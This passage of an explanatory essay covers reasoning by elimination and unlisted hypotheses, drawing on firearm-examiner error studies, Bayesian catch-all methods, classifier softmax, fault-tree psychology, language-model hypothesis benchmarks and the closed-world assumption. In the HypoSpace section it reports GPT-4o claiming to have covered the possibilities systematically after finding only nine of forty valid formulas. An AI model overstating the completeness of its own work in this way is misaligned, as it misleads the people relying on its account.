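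At these rates, the probability is about 75% for the third gun, 25% for the unknown gun and 0.2% for the two excluded guns combined. The examiner is now fifty times less likely to exclude the right gun, but the third gun's probability has risen by less than six percentage points.

Another large study found more false exclusions. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, estimated the rate at 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases, from 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteers. Error rates varied widely between examiners. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), a report with the same error rates, attributes 54 of the 112 errors to thirteen examiners. In a particular case, the error rate of the examiner who did the work would be more useful than the average.

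The next step is to test the third gun. Guyll and colleagues found that an identification raises the odds that two cartridge cases came from the same gun more than 100-fold. In the original example, the odds on the third gun are 2.25 to 1, so an identification would raise them to at least 225 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. If the examiner excluded the third gun too, at the original error rates, the unknown gun would become the most likely source, with a probability of about 67%.

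An inconclusive result would count against the third gun, though it may look like support for the detective's theory because that gun is still the only one the examiner hasn't excluded. Guyll and colleagues found inconclusive results in only 6.5% of same-gun comparisons, against 35.9% of different-gun comparisons. At those rates, an inconclusive result would cut the third gun's probability from 69% to about 29%. Such results are common in practice. Firearm examiners surveyed by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022) reported inconclusive findings in 20% of casework and eliminations in 12%.

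### When an exclusion works as an identification

The statistician Maria Cuellar argues that forensic science pays too little attention to what happens after an exclusion. If investigators believe the pool of suspects or guns is closed, excluding all but one amounts to identifying the last, even if the examiner never claims a match. In *The Neglected Error* (2025), she points out that the examiner has no say in who or what goes into the pool.

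*The Overlooked Risks of Non-Validated Exclusions* (Cuellar, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, includes a formal hypothetical loosely based on a real case. Police investigating a murder have a hair from the scene and three suspects, two Asian men and an African American man. A microscopist decides that the hair did not come from a person of Asian ancestry and draws no further conclusion. The police and the jury conclude that the African American man did it.

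Cuellar expresses this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a suspect is the source, divided by its probability if he is not. She sets it at zero for each Asian man and 100 for the third man. The police are almost sure that one of the three is guilty, which she represents by making the three ratios add up to one million. Since two of them are zero, the third must be one million, so the jury in effect hears evidence ten thousand times stronger than the microscopist's.

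The warning is right, but the arithmetic isn't a standard use of Bayes' rule, which never adds the likelihood ratios of different suspects. The million is also an assumption. In a Bayesian calculation, beliefs about the pool go into the priors. Suppose the third man is one of 1,001 people who are equally likely to have left the hair. His prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and a likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If instead the police are certain that one of the three suspects left it and treat the two exclusions as infallible, his probability is 100% whatever the hair looks like under the microscope.

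Neither certainty would be justified. Cuellar notes that examiners in studies have classified the same hairs differently on different days, and that critics consider it unsound to infer race from hair at all. In her second hypothetical, two brothers are the only suspects, and a hair has no root, so it yields only mitochondrial DNA, which brothers share. A microscopist excludes one brother because his hairs look too different, and the prosecutor says all the evidence points to the other. Nobody has measured how often such an exclusion is wrong, or explained why there are only two suspects.

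In a 2025 paper, she examined whether firearm researchers measure false exclusions. Of the 28 validity studies she reviewed, 45% reported the rates of both false identifications and false exclusions, or equivalent figures. Another 20% did not separate the two kinds of error, and 35% reported no errors or had none. (The percentages must be rounded, since 45% of 28 is not a whole number.) A study that reports only false identifications can make a useless method look perfect, because an examiner who excluded every gun would never make a false identification.

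The 28 studies came from a review by Cuellar and colleagues that criticised the studies' methods. In reply, *Towards cumulative forensic science* (2026) argues that a study with a single flaw can still contribute to the evidence, but accepts that the research as a whole has not avoided the flaws the review identified.

Exclusions based on class characteristics need a measured error rate like any others, even when they seem obvious. Class characteristics are features of a gun's design, such as its calibre, as opposed to the accidental scratches that distinguish one gun from another of the same model. If a bullet's calibre doesn't fit a gun, the gun can't have fired it. But examiners can disagree about whether two items belong to the same class. Cuellar cites a proficiency test in which 80 examiners attributed their exclusions to class differences, while 56 said that the class characteristics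 were the same and only individual marks differed.

Cuellar makes five recommendations:

- Validity studies should report the rates of both false identifications and false exclusions.
- Researchers should test "common sense" exclusions and develop objective measures of how difficult a comparison is.
- The Association of Firearm and Toolmark Examiners, the main professional body, urges special caution about exclusions based on individual marks. It should urge the same caution about identifications, and any extra information that examiners ask for should be relevant to the comparison.
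- Examiners should warn investigators not to identify a source by process of elimination.
- Researchers should not let their treatment of inconclusive results distort the error rates.

The fourth recommendation addresses the larger risk in the gun example, the 23% chance that the source is a gun outside the pool. As a flat rule it is too strict, because excluding other guns raises the probability that the remaining one is the source, and sometimes there is good evidence that the pool is complete. Investigators would be more accurate if they stated how likely they think it is that the source lies outside the pool, and why.

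Cuellar also wants examiners not to know that a pool exists, which makes sense in Bayesian terms. If the examiner leans towards a match because only one gun is left, and the jury then combines the examiner's opinion with that same fact, the jury counts the fact twice.

Examiners sometimes assume on their own that a match must be among the items they are given. In a 2023 proficiency test, they had to decide whether any of four bullets came from the same gun as a reference bullet. None did. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun, and almost everyone excluded it. Scurich and Albright (2026) report in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that 19.2% of the answers for the other three were false identifications. The professional association interviewed some of the examiners who made these errors and found that some had been "assuming an identification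 had to be present".

The 19.2% does not estimate how often examiners err in real cases. Scurich and Albright note that the bullets varied between test kits, and that nobody knows how the difficulty compares with casework. Some examiners also misunderstood their laboratory's rules on inconclusive answers and guessed. Still, the test revealed a danger that many earlier studies could not have. Most of them used what Guyll and colleagues call a closed-set design, in which every cartridge case has a match. An examiner can do well on such a test by choosing the closest candidate each time.

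### What does "something else" predict?

The unknown gun was an easy catch-all to work with. If an unknown gun is the source, neither of the tested guns is, so we would expect the examiner to exclude each of them 90% of the time. "Something else" usually implies nothing so definite, which was Barnard's complaint to Savage about the penny.

The likelihood of the catch-all hypothesis would have to be an average over all the hypotheses it contains, weighted by their probabilities. Calculating that average requires listing those hypotheses and saying how probable each one is and what it predicts, but the catch-all exists because nobody has done that.

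Sometimes the gap has a limited effect, because a likelihood must lie between 0 and 1. If we keep the prior of 0.1 for "something else" in the gun example but treat its likelihood as unknown, the third gun's probability must still be between about 66% and 90%.

In other cases the limits do not help. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and 20% if it does not. All five tests are positive. A careless kitchen would produce this result about once in 3,000 visits, and a careful one about once in ten billion. If she started with equal priors for the two, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

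Then she realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. Suppose she had reserved 1% for "something else". If contamination accounts for all of that 1%, it is now about 98% probable, and the careless kitchen is less than 2% probable. Before she thought of contamination, she could only have said that the probability of a careless kitchen was between 2% and nearly 100%.

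The difference is that the surviving gun hypothesis predicted the test results well, while the careless kitchen hypothesis predicted them very badly and only did better than its rival. A catch-all hypothesis with a small prior probability can end up far more probable than a survivor that predicted the evidence so badly. An investigator whose last remaining hypothesis makes the evidence an extraordinary coincidence should therefore suspect that the list is incomplete.

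Philosophers have proposed several ways to handle a catch-all hypothesis whose likelihood nobody knows. In 1970, Abner Shimony wanted scientists to include one but not to give it a numerical prior. John Earman described new theories as being "shaved off" from it. On this account, the catch-all holds a reserve of probability, and each new theory gets its prior from the reserve, which leaves the probabilities of older theories unchanged. Scientists can sometimes use past data to estimate how large the reserve should be. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Earman himself had doubts, because later theories would get smaller and smaller priors, and because a scientific revolution changes more than one slice of the catch-all.

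Wenmackers and Romeijn formalize the reserve by writing the catch-all's prior and likelihood as symbols without values. These symbols appear in the probability of every named hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, object that the meaning of these symbols is unclear. For instance, it is hard to see how a reserve with no definite size could limit the prior of a new hypothesis.

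A second method only compares the hypotheses on the current list, without assigning them absolute probabilities. In the gun example, the third gun is 18 times as probable as either of the excluded guns, whatever we believe about unknown guns. Sterkenburg and de Heide think this is closer to how statisticians work, since they normally calculate within a model without vouching for it. But a jury has to decide whether the defendant's gun fired the shot, and it can't do that just by learning that two other guns are less likely.

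Someone comparing the hypotheses on a list also needs a rule for adding a new one. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose giving the new hypothesis some probability p and multiplying the probabilities of all the others by (1 − p). Suppose a detective who ignored unknown guns has reached 90% for the third gun and 5% for each of the two excluded ones. An informant mentions a fourth gun, and the detective gives it 25%. The third gun falls to 67.5% and the excluded guns to 3.75% each, so the third is still 18 times as probable as either of them. The rule doesn't specify how to choose p.

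An ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the truth will, under standard conditions, eventually make predictions that agree with it. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that these open-minded methods lose that guarantee even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis, because people can keep proposing false ones tailored to fit all the past data. Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a version of the guarantee by restricting the priors of new hypotheses and not letting old data count for or against them. Under this rule, the food inspector could not treat the five positive results as evidence of contaminated strips, and would have to try a strip on something she knew to be clean.

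One could also try to avoid the problem by including every hypothesis from the start. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a scheme that gives each hypothesis a prior of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. A hypothesis has a prior even before anyone thinks of it. Hypotheses contrived to fit the data tend to need long programs, so they start with low priors. But there is no general procedure for calculating K, so the scheme is an ideal that an investigator with three guns on the table can't use.

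### Classifiers with a fixed list

Many image classifiers make the detective's assumption in their last step of arithmetic. A network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and horses first computes a score z for each class. It usually converts these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(class i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3)]

The three results always add up to 1. The formula matches Bayes' rule with exp(z) as the weight of each class and no catch-all term in the sum. It gives probabilities on the assumption that the picture shows a cat, a dog or a horse.

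Suppose someone gives the network a picture of a tractor and it computes scores of 1 for cat, 0 for dog and −3 for horse. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. Lowering the dog score to −4 would raise the probability of cat to 98% by nearly eliminating dog, even though the cat score stays the same. Adding 10 to all three original scores would not change the probabilities, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. It discards their overall level, which might have shown that the picture matched every class poorly.

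A designer can add a fourth class called "other" and train the network on assorted pictures with that label. This helps with things that resemble those pictures, but the network learns the class only from the examples someone chose for it. The designer can instead give each class its own yes-or-no output, so that all the scores can be low at once. Even then, the network may give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data.

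In 2013 Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalized this problem as open-set recognition, in which a system must sort examples of the classes it knows and reject examples of classes that were absent from its training. In 2016 Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult proposed OpenMax as a replacement for softmax. OpenMax measures how far a new picture's scores lie from the typical scores for each known class. If they are unusually far away, it moves some of the probability to an "unknown" class. This reserves probability for the catch-all, in an amount that depends on the picture.

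Good training may matter more than specialised methods for detecting unknown classes. Sagar Vaze and colleagues reported in 2022 that classifiers better at telling the known classes apart were also better at spotting unknown ones. They improved an ordinary classifier and had it reject any picture whose highest score before softmax was low. This rule performed about as well as the best specialised method they compared it with. It uses the overall level of the scores, which softmax removes.

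The designer still has to choose how low a score must be before the system rejects a picture. With a strict cut-off the system rejects many unusual cats, and with a lenient one it accepts tractors. Unknown classes that resemble known ones are also harder to detect, so a system that reliably rejects tractors may still label a fox as a dog.

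## How people and language models draw up the list

An image classifier gets its list of classes from its designer. An engineer with a broken website has to think of the possible causes, and so does a chatbot asked to help. The history of science suggests that people often leave out the right explanation, but it is hard to measure how much they miss because nobody has the full list to compare theirs with. Psychologists have avoided this problem by deleting items from a list to see whether people notice the gap. Computer scientists have given language models puzzles small enough for a program to find every valid answer.

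### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people judge the possible reasons a car will not start. They presented the reasons as a fault tree, a diagram that divides the causes of a failure into branches and lists specific faults on each. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of nuclear plants and other complicated systems.

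Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for three groups of college students. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. One group saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". The other two groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned all three groups that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities". These were the average answers:

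| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other problems" if it had absorbed the missing branches | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

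Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't make that fault less common, so "all other problems" should have risen by the share the missing branches had in the full tree. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, that share was 39 of every 100 failures, but "all other problems" rose by only 6. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing, the share was 53, but the category rose by only 15. The students assigned the rest to the branches they could still see.

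Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. When the tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, they gave "all other problems" 21.5%. It should have been 44.1%, judging by the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems" and the students moved only 16%. However, only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

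All three groups were judging the same kind of failure, so their differing answers can't all be right. The full tree didn't necessarily produce the accurate answers, because naming six causes may have led people to overrate them.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. In a safety assessment, that would mean underestimating the total risk. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, which failed on several early flights because its designers had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Even careful estimates of the risks the designers knew about would have left this one out.

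The effect may be due to availability, meaning that people don't think of faults the tree leaves out. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation and two others, ambiguity and credibility, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The borders between branches are ambiguous, so someone might count a bad starter motor as a battery problem. Someone who finds the tree credible might assume it includes the important causes.

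### Why naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggested that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is:

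P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s stands for support. The theory's main assumption is that "unpacking" a description, by listing the possibilities it covers, can raise its support but never lower it.

Suppose a driver's support for a flat battery is 30, and for "any other cause" 20. The driver judges the probability of a flat battery to be 30/50, or 60%. If someone replaces "any other cause" with "a faulty starter, an ignition fault or any other cause", the support for the alternative might rise to 40. The judged probability of a flat battery then falls to 30/70, or about 43%, although the driver has learned nothing new about the car.

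Doctors show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", with the last getting 50% on average. The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis got 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

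The longer list may have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked, but forgetting isn't the whole explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living for one to ten years, or living for more than ten. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. No doctor forgets that a patient might live for five years, so the doctors more likely paid too much attention to the outcome they were asked about.

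The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Medical students in Toronto put the same man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and a separate group put his chance of dying at 21%. Support theory predicts this, because both groups compared the same two descriptions.

The wording can also change what people do. Other Toronto students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the text named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break down broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. For the engineer with the broken website, that would mean asking what "something else" might be before deciding how likely it is.

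Unpacking doesn't always raise the probability people give. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested 162 students on questions about people such as Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hated "some types of pets". Others judged whether she hated "horses or some other types of pets", which covers the same possibilities. Across the questions, adding an untypical example like horses lowered the average judgment from 56% to 45%. Adding a typical example, such as tarantulas, made almost no difference.

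Studying the word "horses" in a list beforehand also had no effect, so an unlikely example lowered the judgment only when it was part of the question. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people usually judge a category by its typical members, and that they may average the support for the examples instead of adding it up. Support theory would need some changes to allow for this. An engineer who unpacks "something else" into sunspots and sabotage could take it less seriously than before, so "an expired certificate" would be a better example to start with.

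### Counting the hypotheses a model leaves out

Fault-tree experiments compare one group's answers with another's. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, can compare a language model's list with the complete one, because they use puzzles for which a program can generate every valid hypothesis. There are three kinds:

- **Causal graphs.** The model sees what happens when an experimenter disturbs one part of a system at a time, and proposes a diagram of which parts affect which. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes C, and disturbing C changes nothing else. Then A affects B and B affects C, but A might also affect C directly, so two diagrams fit.
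- **Stacks of blocks.** The model sees a grid from above and proposes how high each stack is. If three squares are occupied and a stack can have up to three blocks, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid arrangements.
- **Inheritance rules.** The model sees whether some parents and their offspring have a trait, and proposes a logical formula for inheriting it. If both parents have the trait and so does the child, "mother and father", "mother or father" and "mother" all fit.

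The model usually makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, and uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal. Recovery is the share of the valid hypotheses that the model finds. Suppose there are ten valid hypotheses and a model makes ten proposals. Eight fit, and the only repeats are three of those eight. Validity is then 80%, uniqueness 70% and recovery 50%.

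Recovery fell as the puzzles got harder, by very different amounts. Each cell gives the average recovery on the easiest and then the hardest of three levels:

| Model | Causal graphs | Blocks | Inheritance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% → 99% | 100% → 99% | 100% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% → 99% | 100% → 95% | 100% → 47% |
| Grok 4 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 89% → 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% → 80% | 96% → 85% | 83% → 36% |
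| Claude Opus 4 | 78% → 51% | 100% → 49% | 70% → 24% |
| GPT-4o | 61% → 7% | 59% → 14% | 38% → 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% → 2% | 19% → 6% | 29% → 11% |

Most of the stronger models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are not reasoning models. GPT-4o had the highest validity on the hardest inheritance puzzles, at 68%, but found only 14% of the valid rules. Checking its answers one by one would have given a good impression of it without revealing how many rules it had missed.

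Since the three best models had almost perfect scores on the graphs and blocks, Chen and colleagues gave them larger versions. Every proposal was still valid, but with 160 possible graphs, GPT-5 found 71%, Gemini 72% and Grok 58%. With 125 possible block arrangements, they found 75%, 65% and 79% respectively. The models could have proposed the missing hypotheses in the attempts they used to repeat earlier ones.

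In a test based on real data about six yeast genes, GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every valid hypothesis, and three of the other models found none. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

### Nine hypotheses out of forty

Chen and colleagues also looked at how models explain why they stop. They gave three models an inheritance puzzle with a single observation and 40 valid formulas, and asked them to reason step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 formulas, Grok 4 found 22 and GPT-4o found 9. Gemini and Grok wrote that they stopped because they had produced enough. GPT-4o claimed to have covered the possibilities systematically.

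GPT-4o had stated a false completeness premise. If it had then ruled out eight of its nine formulas and accepted the last, its claim of systematic coverage would have made the conclusion look much safer than it was.

This is only one puzzle, and Chen and colleagues classified the reasons for stopping by searching for phrases such as "all possible" and "sufficient". The scoring also counts "mother" and "mother, and also mother or father" as two hypotheses, although they give the same answer for every family. With two parents who each either have the trait or don't, only 16 rules differ in any of their predictions, and a single observation leaves eight of them. The 40 formulas therefore represent at most eight different rules. GPT-4o missed most of the formulas, but it may have missed far fewer of the rules that another observation could tell apart.

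The same caution applies to the finding that, in the hardest inheritance puzzles, no model recovered any of the most complicated formulas, those with four or five logical operators. Some of these formulas are long-winded versions of simpler rules. In the graph puzzles, however, an extra arrow matters, because if A affects C directly, it will still do so when an experimenter holds B fixed.

### Why more attempts may not help

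Chen and colleagues give a simple mathematical reason why a model can keep producing valid hypotheses and still miss most of the valid ones. Suppose a model draws hypotheses independently, with the same probabilities each time. If a hypothesis has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, the hypothesis has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100 draws.

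Now suppose the model has K favourite hypotheses with a combined probability of α. We can limit the number of different hypotheses it will find:

1. The favourites can contribute at most K.
2. Each draw has a probability of 1 − α of landing outside the favourites, so on average N(1 − α) draws do.
3. Each of those draws adds at most one new hypothesis.
4. So the average number of different hypotheses after N draws is at most K + N(1 − α).

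For example, if there are 160 valid hypotheses and 20 favourites take up 95% of the probability, a model that draws 160 times will produce at most 20 + 160 × 0.05 = 28 different valid hypotheses on average. The model would need at least 2,800 draws for this upper limit to reach 160, and probably many more to find them all, because draws outside the favourites can repeat too. It will never produce a valid hypothesis that has zero probability.

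The bound applies to any process that draws this way, but it matters only when the model strongly prefers a few hypotheses. It also assumes independent draws, whereas the models in HypoSpace could use their earlier proposals. Someone drawing at random, with replacement, from 160 equally likely graphs would find about 63% of them in 160 draws. GPT-5 and Gemini did slightly better than that on the large graph puzzles, and Grok did slightly worse. So these models repeated themselves, but their results don't suggest a preference as strong as 20 favourites with 95% of the probability.

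The results on the hard inheritance puzzles fit the pessimistic picture better. Chen and colleagues let three models make three times as many proposals as there were valid formulas. Picking from the valid formulas uniformly at random that many times would have found about 95% of them. GPT-4o found 13%, Claude Opus 4 found 26% and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 37%, 10 points lower than with the normal number of attempts. Changing the settings that control the randomness of a model's output didn't reliably help either.

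It worked better, for some models, to ask for particular kinds of hypothesis. Instead of letting the model choose, Chen and colleagues requested formulas with no operators, then one, then two, and so on. Recovery rose for four of the seven models:

| Model | Ordinary prompting | Asking by complexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17.9% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | 33.3% | 37.2% |
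| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.2% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.6% | 6.4% |

Grok 4 found 17% of the complicated formulas this way, having found none before. The stronger GPT-5 and Gemini lost more simple formulas than they gained complicated ones. The method also benefited from information that a real investigator would lack, because Chen and colleagues divided the attempts according to the actual number of valid formulas at each level. An engineer, for example, doesn't know in advance how many of the possible causes involve two simultaneous faults.

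### Explanations that are valid but wasteful

A model could also fill its list with poor hypotheses. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models find the simplest explanation of a set of facts. They described small worlds with made-up kinds of creatures, removed some of the general rules, and asked models to propose rules that would explain the observations.

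To illustrate with real animals, suppose a model is told that rats and squirrels are rodents, and that two rats and a squirrel are mammals. "All rodents are mammals" explains all three observations. "All rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together also explain them, but use two rules instead of one. Sun and Saparov call an answer weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it also matches the rules they removed. They measure economy by dividing the average number of times each proposed rule helps explain an observation by the same average for the removed rules. Here the removed rule, "all rodents are mammals", helps three times, and the two narrower rules help an average of 1.5 times each, so the two-rule answer scores 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

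In worlds with one level of categories and one missing rule, every model was more than 80% accurate by both standards. Accuracy fell in larger worlds and when several rules were missing. GPT-5.4 and o3, the strongest reasoning models in the test, did better than Llama 3 70B, but they often gave answers that explained everything without being the simplest. Some models repeated an observation as its own explanation, or got a rule backwards and proposed that all mammals were cats.

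This is consistent with HypoSpace, in which models favoured simple formulas too much, because a preference for short statements doesn't help a model notice that one broader statement could replace several narrow ones. "All rats are mammals" is just as short as "all rodents are mammals". In Sun and Saparov's test, the simplest answer was correct by design, but with real causes it may not be. For example, a website can go down because of two separate faults on the same morning.

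Training on similar puzzles raised the strong accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 11 percentage points in the smallest worlds but by only 1.5 in the largest.

### Looking outside the current hypothesis

Someone whose first idea is too narrow can correct it with the right test, but the psychologist Peter Wason showed in 1960 that people find this hard. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many people guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, because the real rule was any increasing sequence. Only a triple that broke their guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3, could have shown them it was too narrow.

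*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turned this into a game for language models. The model sees three words from a narrow category, such as three vertebrates, when the hidden rule is the broader "animals". It then has 20 turns to propose other triples, learn whether each one fits, and guess the rule when it is ready. If its hypothesis is "vertebrates", proposing three more vertebrates always gets a yes. Proposing three insects also gets a yes, which refutes the hypothesis.

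Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. The best model without built-in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%, but some small reasoning models did worse, including GPT-5-Nano at 12%. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were cases that its own hypothesis predicted would fit the rule, compared with between 66% and 82% for the models without built-in reasoning.

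Models that relied more on such confirming tests won fewer games, and Bertolazzi and colleagues found the same pattern across individual games after allowing for differences between models. Each model also judged its own games, but wrong feedback doesn't seem to explain the failures, because games in which a human checker found a judging error were about as likely to end in success as the others. This comparison is rough, since the checker looked at only one test and one guess per game.

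Bertolazzi and colleagues don't claim that confirming tests are always a mistake. Such a test can refute a hypothesis that is too broad. If the hypothesis is "animals" and the rule is "birds", three dogs fit the hypothesis but get a no. In the game, though, the models' hypotheses are mostly too narrow, as is an engineer's list that leaves out the real cause. For that engineer, the equivalent of proposing insects would be a test that goes beyond the listed causes, such as opening the site without encryption.

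A model can also keep looking but in the wrong places. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered a rule about spelling at some point, such as all the words starting with the same letter. The spelling rules may not have caused the losses, since a model may turn to them late in the game after running out of good ideas.

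## When a missing record is taken to mean "no"

The engineer with the broken website ruled out the update only because the log listed no recent release. People often rule out a candidate this way, without any direct evidence against it, because it is missing from a record that should have included it.

The traveller with the train timetable reasoned in the same way. How much the engineer can infer from the missing entry depends on how many releases the log misses. Suppose the probability of a faulty update starts at 30%, as before, and the log is the only evidence. The missing entry lowers that probability to about 2% if the log records 95% of releases, but only to about 18% if it records half of them. Treating the missing entry as a definite "no" assumes that the log never misses a release.

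### The closed-world rule in symbols

Reiter stated this assumption formally in his paper on databases, which appeared in print in 1978. Let DB stand for all the facts and rules in a database, and let DB ⊢ P mean that P follows from them. The closed-world assumption adds a set N of negative facts:

N = { not P : P is a basic fact and DB ⊬ P }

A basic fact is a single statement about named things, such as "teacher c teaches student B". An answer must follow from DB alone under the open-world assumption, but it may follow from DB and N together under the closed-world assumption.

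Reiter's example has four teachers, three students and four recorded teacher-student pairs. Teachers a and b teach student B. If we ask who does not teach B, the open-world answer is empty, because nothing in the database shows that any teacher doesn't teach B. The closed-world answer is c and d, because neither is recorded as teaching B. There are twelve possible pairs, so the closed-world assumption adds eight negative facts that nobody had to enter.

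Programming languages such as Prolog apply a similar rule while a program runs. Prolog accepts "not P" if it tries to prove P and fails, which is called negation as failure. For example, a monitoring program might contain the rule "if there was no release since Friday, the update is not to blame". If the program searches for a release and finds none, it concludes that the update is not to blame. If someone later adds a forgotten release to the log, the program will no longer reach that conclusion, whereas adding a premise to a valid deduction never invalidates its conclusion.

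In 1978 Keith Clark showed that negation as failure is sound if we read a program's rules as stronger than they were written. "The site goes down if the database crashes" and "the site goes down if an update breaks it" become "the site goes down if and only if the database crashes or an update breaks it". Schubert's axiom about the painted wall strengthens a rule in the same way. The search for a proof of P must also run to the end, because stopping early doesn't show whether P can be proved.

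### Two missing records and a contradiction

The closed-world assumption can produce a contradiction when a database contains an "or". Suppose all we know is "A or B". Neither A nor B follows from this, so the rule adds both "not A" and "not B", which cannot both be true if "A or B" is true.

Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses. These include plain facts and rules with a single positive conclusion, such as "if a service has passed its tests and has approval, it may deploy". "A or B" is not a Horn clause, because it leaves open which of two positive statements is true.

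An argument by elimination starts with this kind of statement, as the engineer's did in claiming that one of three listed causes had occurred. If there is no record of any of the three, treating every missing record as a "no" contradicts that claim. If the engineer rules out only two causes this way, the third is left as the explanation, but ruling out a different two would have left a different one. The missing records alone cannot justify the choice of which two to rule out.

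Jack Minker proposed a more cautious rule, the generalized closed-world assumption. Roughly, it treats P as false only if P is false in every minimal way of making the database true. "A or B" can be made true in two minimal ways, A alone or B alone, so the rule assumes neither is false. It still treats an unmentioned C as false. The rule avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't help the engineer choose between A and B.

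The local closed-world assumption can help because it uses information about the sources. If every release has to pass through the logging system, the engineer can treat the update log as complete and use it to rule out an update. Nobody keeps a complete record of network faults, so a network failure is still possible even if nobody reported one, and the engineer needs a test to rule it out.

Information can also be complete for a single place. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes an agent that looks for objects in a simulated household. The agent may conclude that an object is not in a container only after inspecting the container and receiving a complete list of its contents. If a drawer is empty, the agent still can't conclude that the object is missing from the rest of the house.

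The local rule can still produce a useful contradiction if someone declares too many records complete. Suppose the engineer had good evidence that the records of crashes, releases and network faults were all complete, and none had an entry for that morning. All three causes would then be ruled out, and the engineer would have a reason to look for a fourth, such as the expired certificate. An engineer who stops when one candidate is left would not discover the contradiction.

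### The same facts under three rules

Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, tested whether language models can apply these rules when the prompt states which one to use. Each test instance contains some facts, some explicit negative facts, some rules and a statement to judge. A program works out the correct answer in this order:

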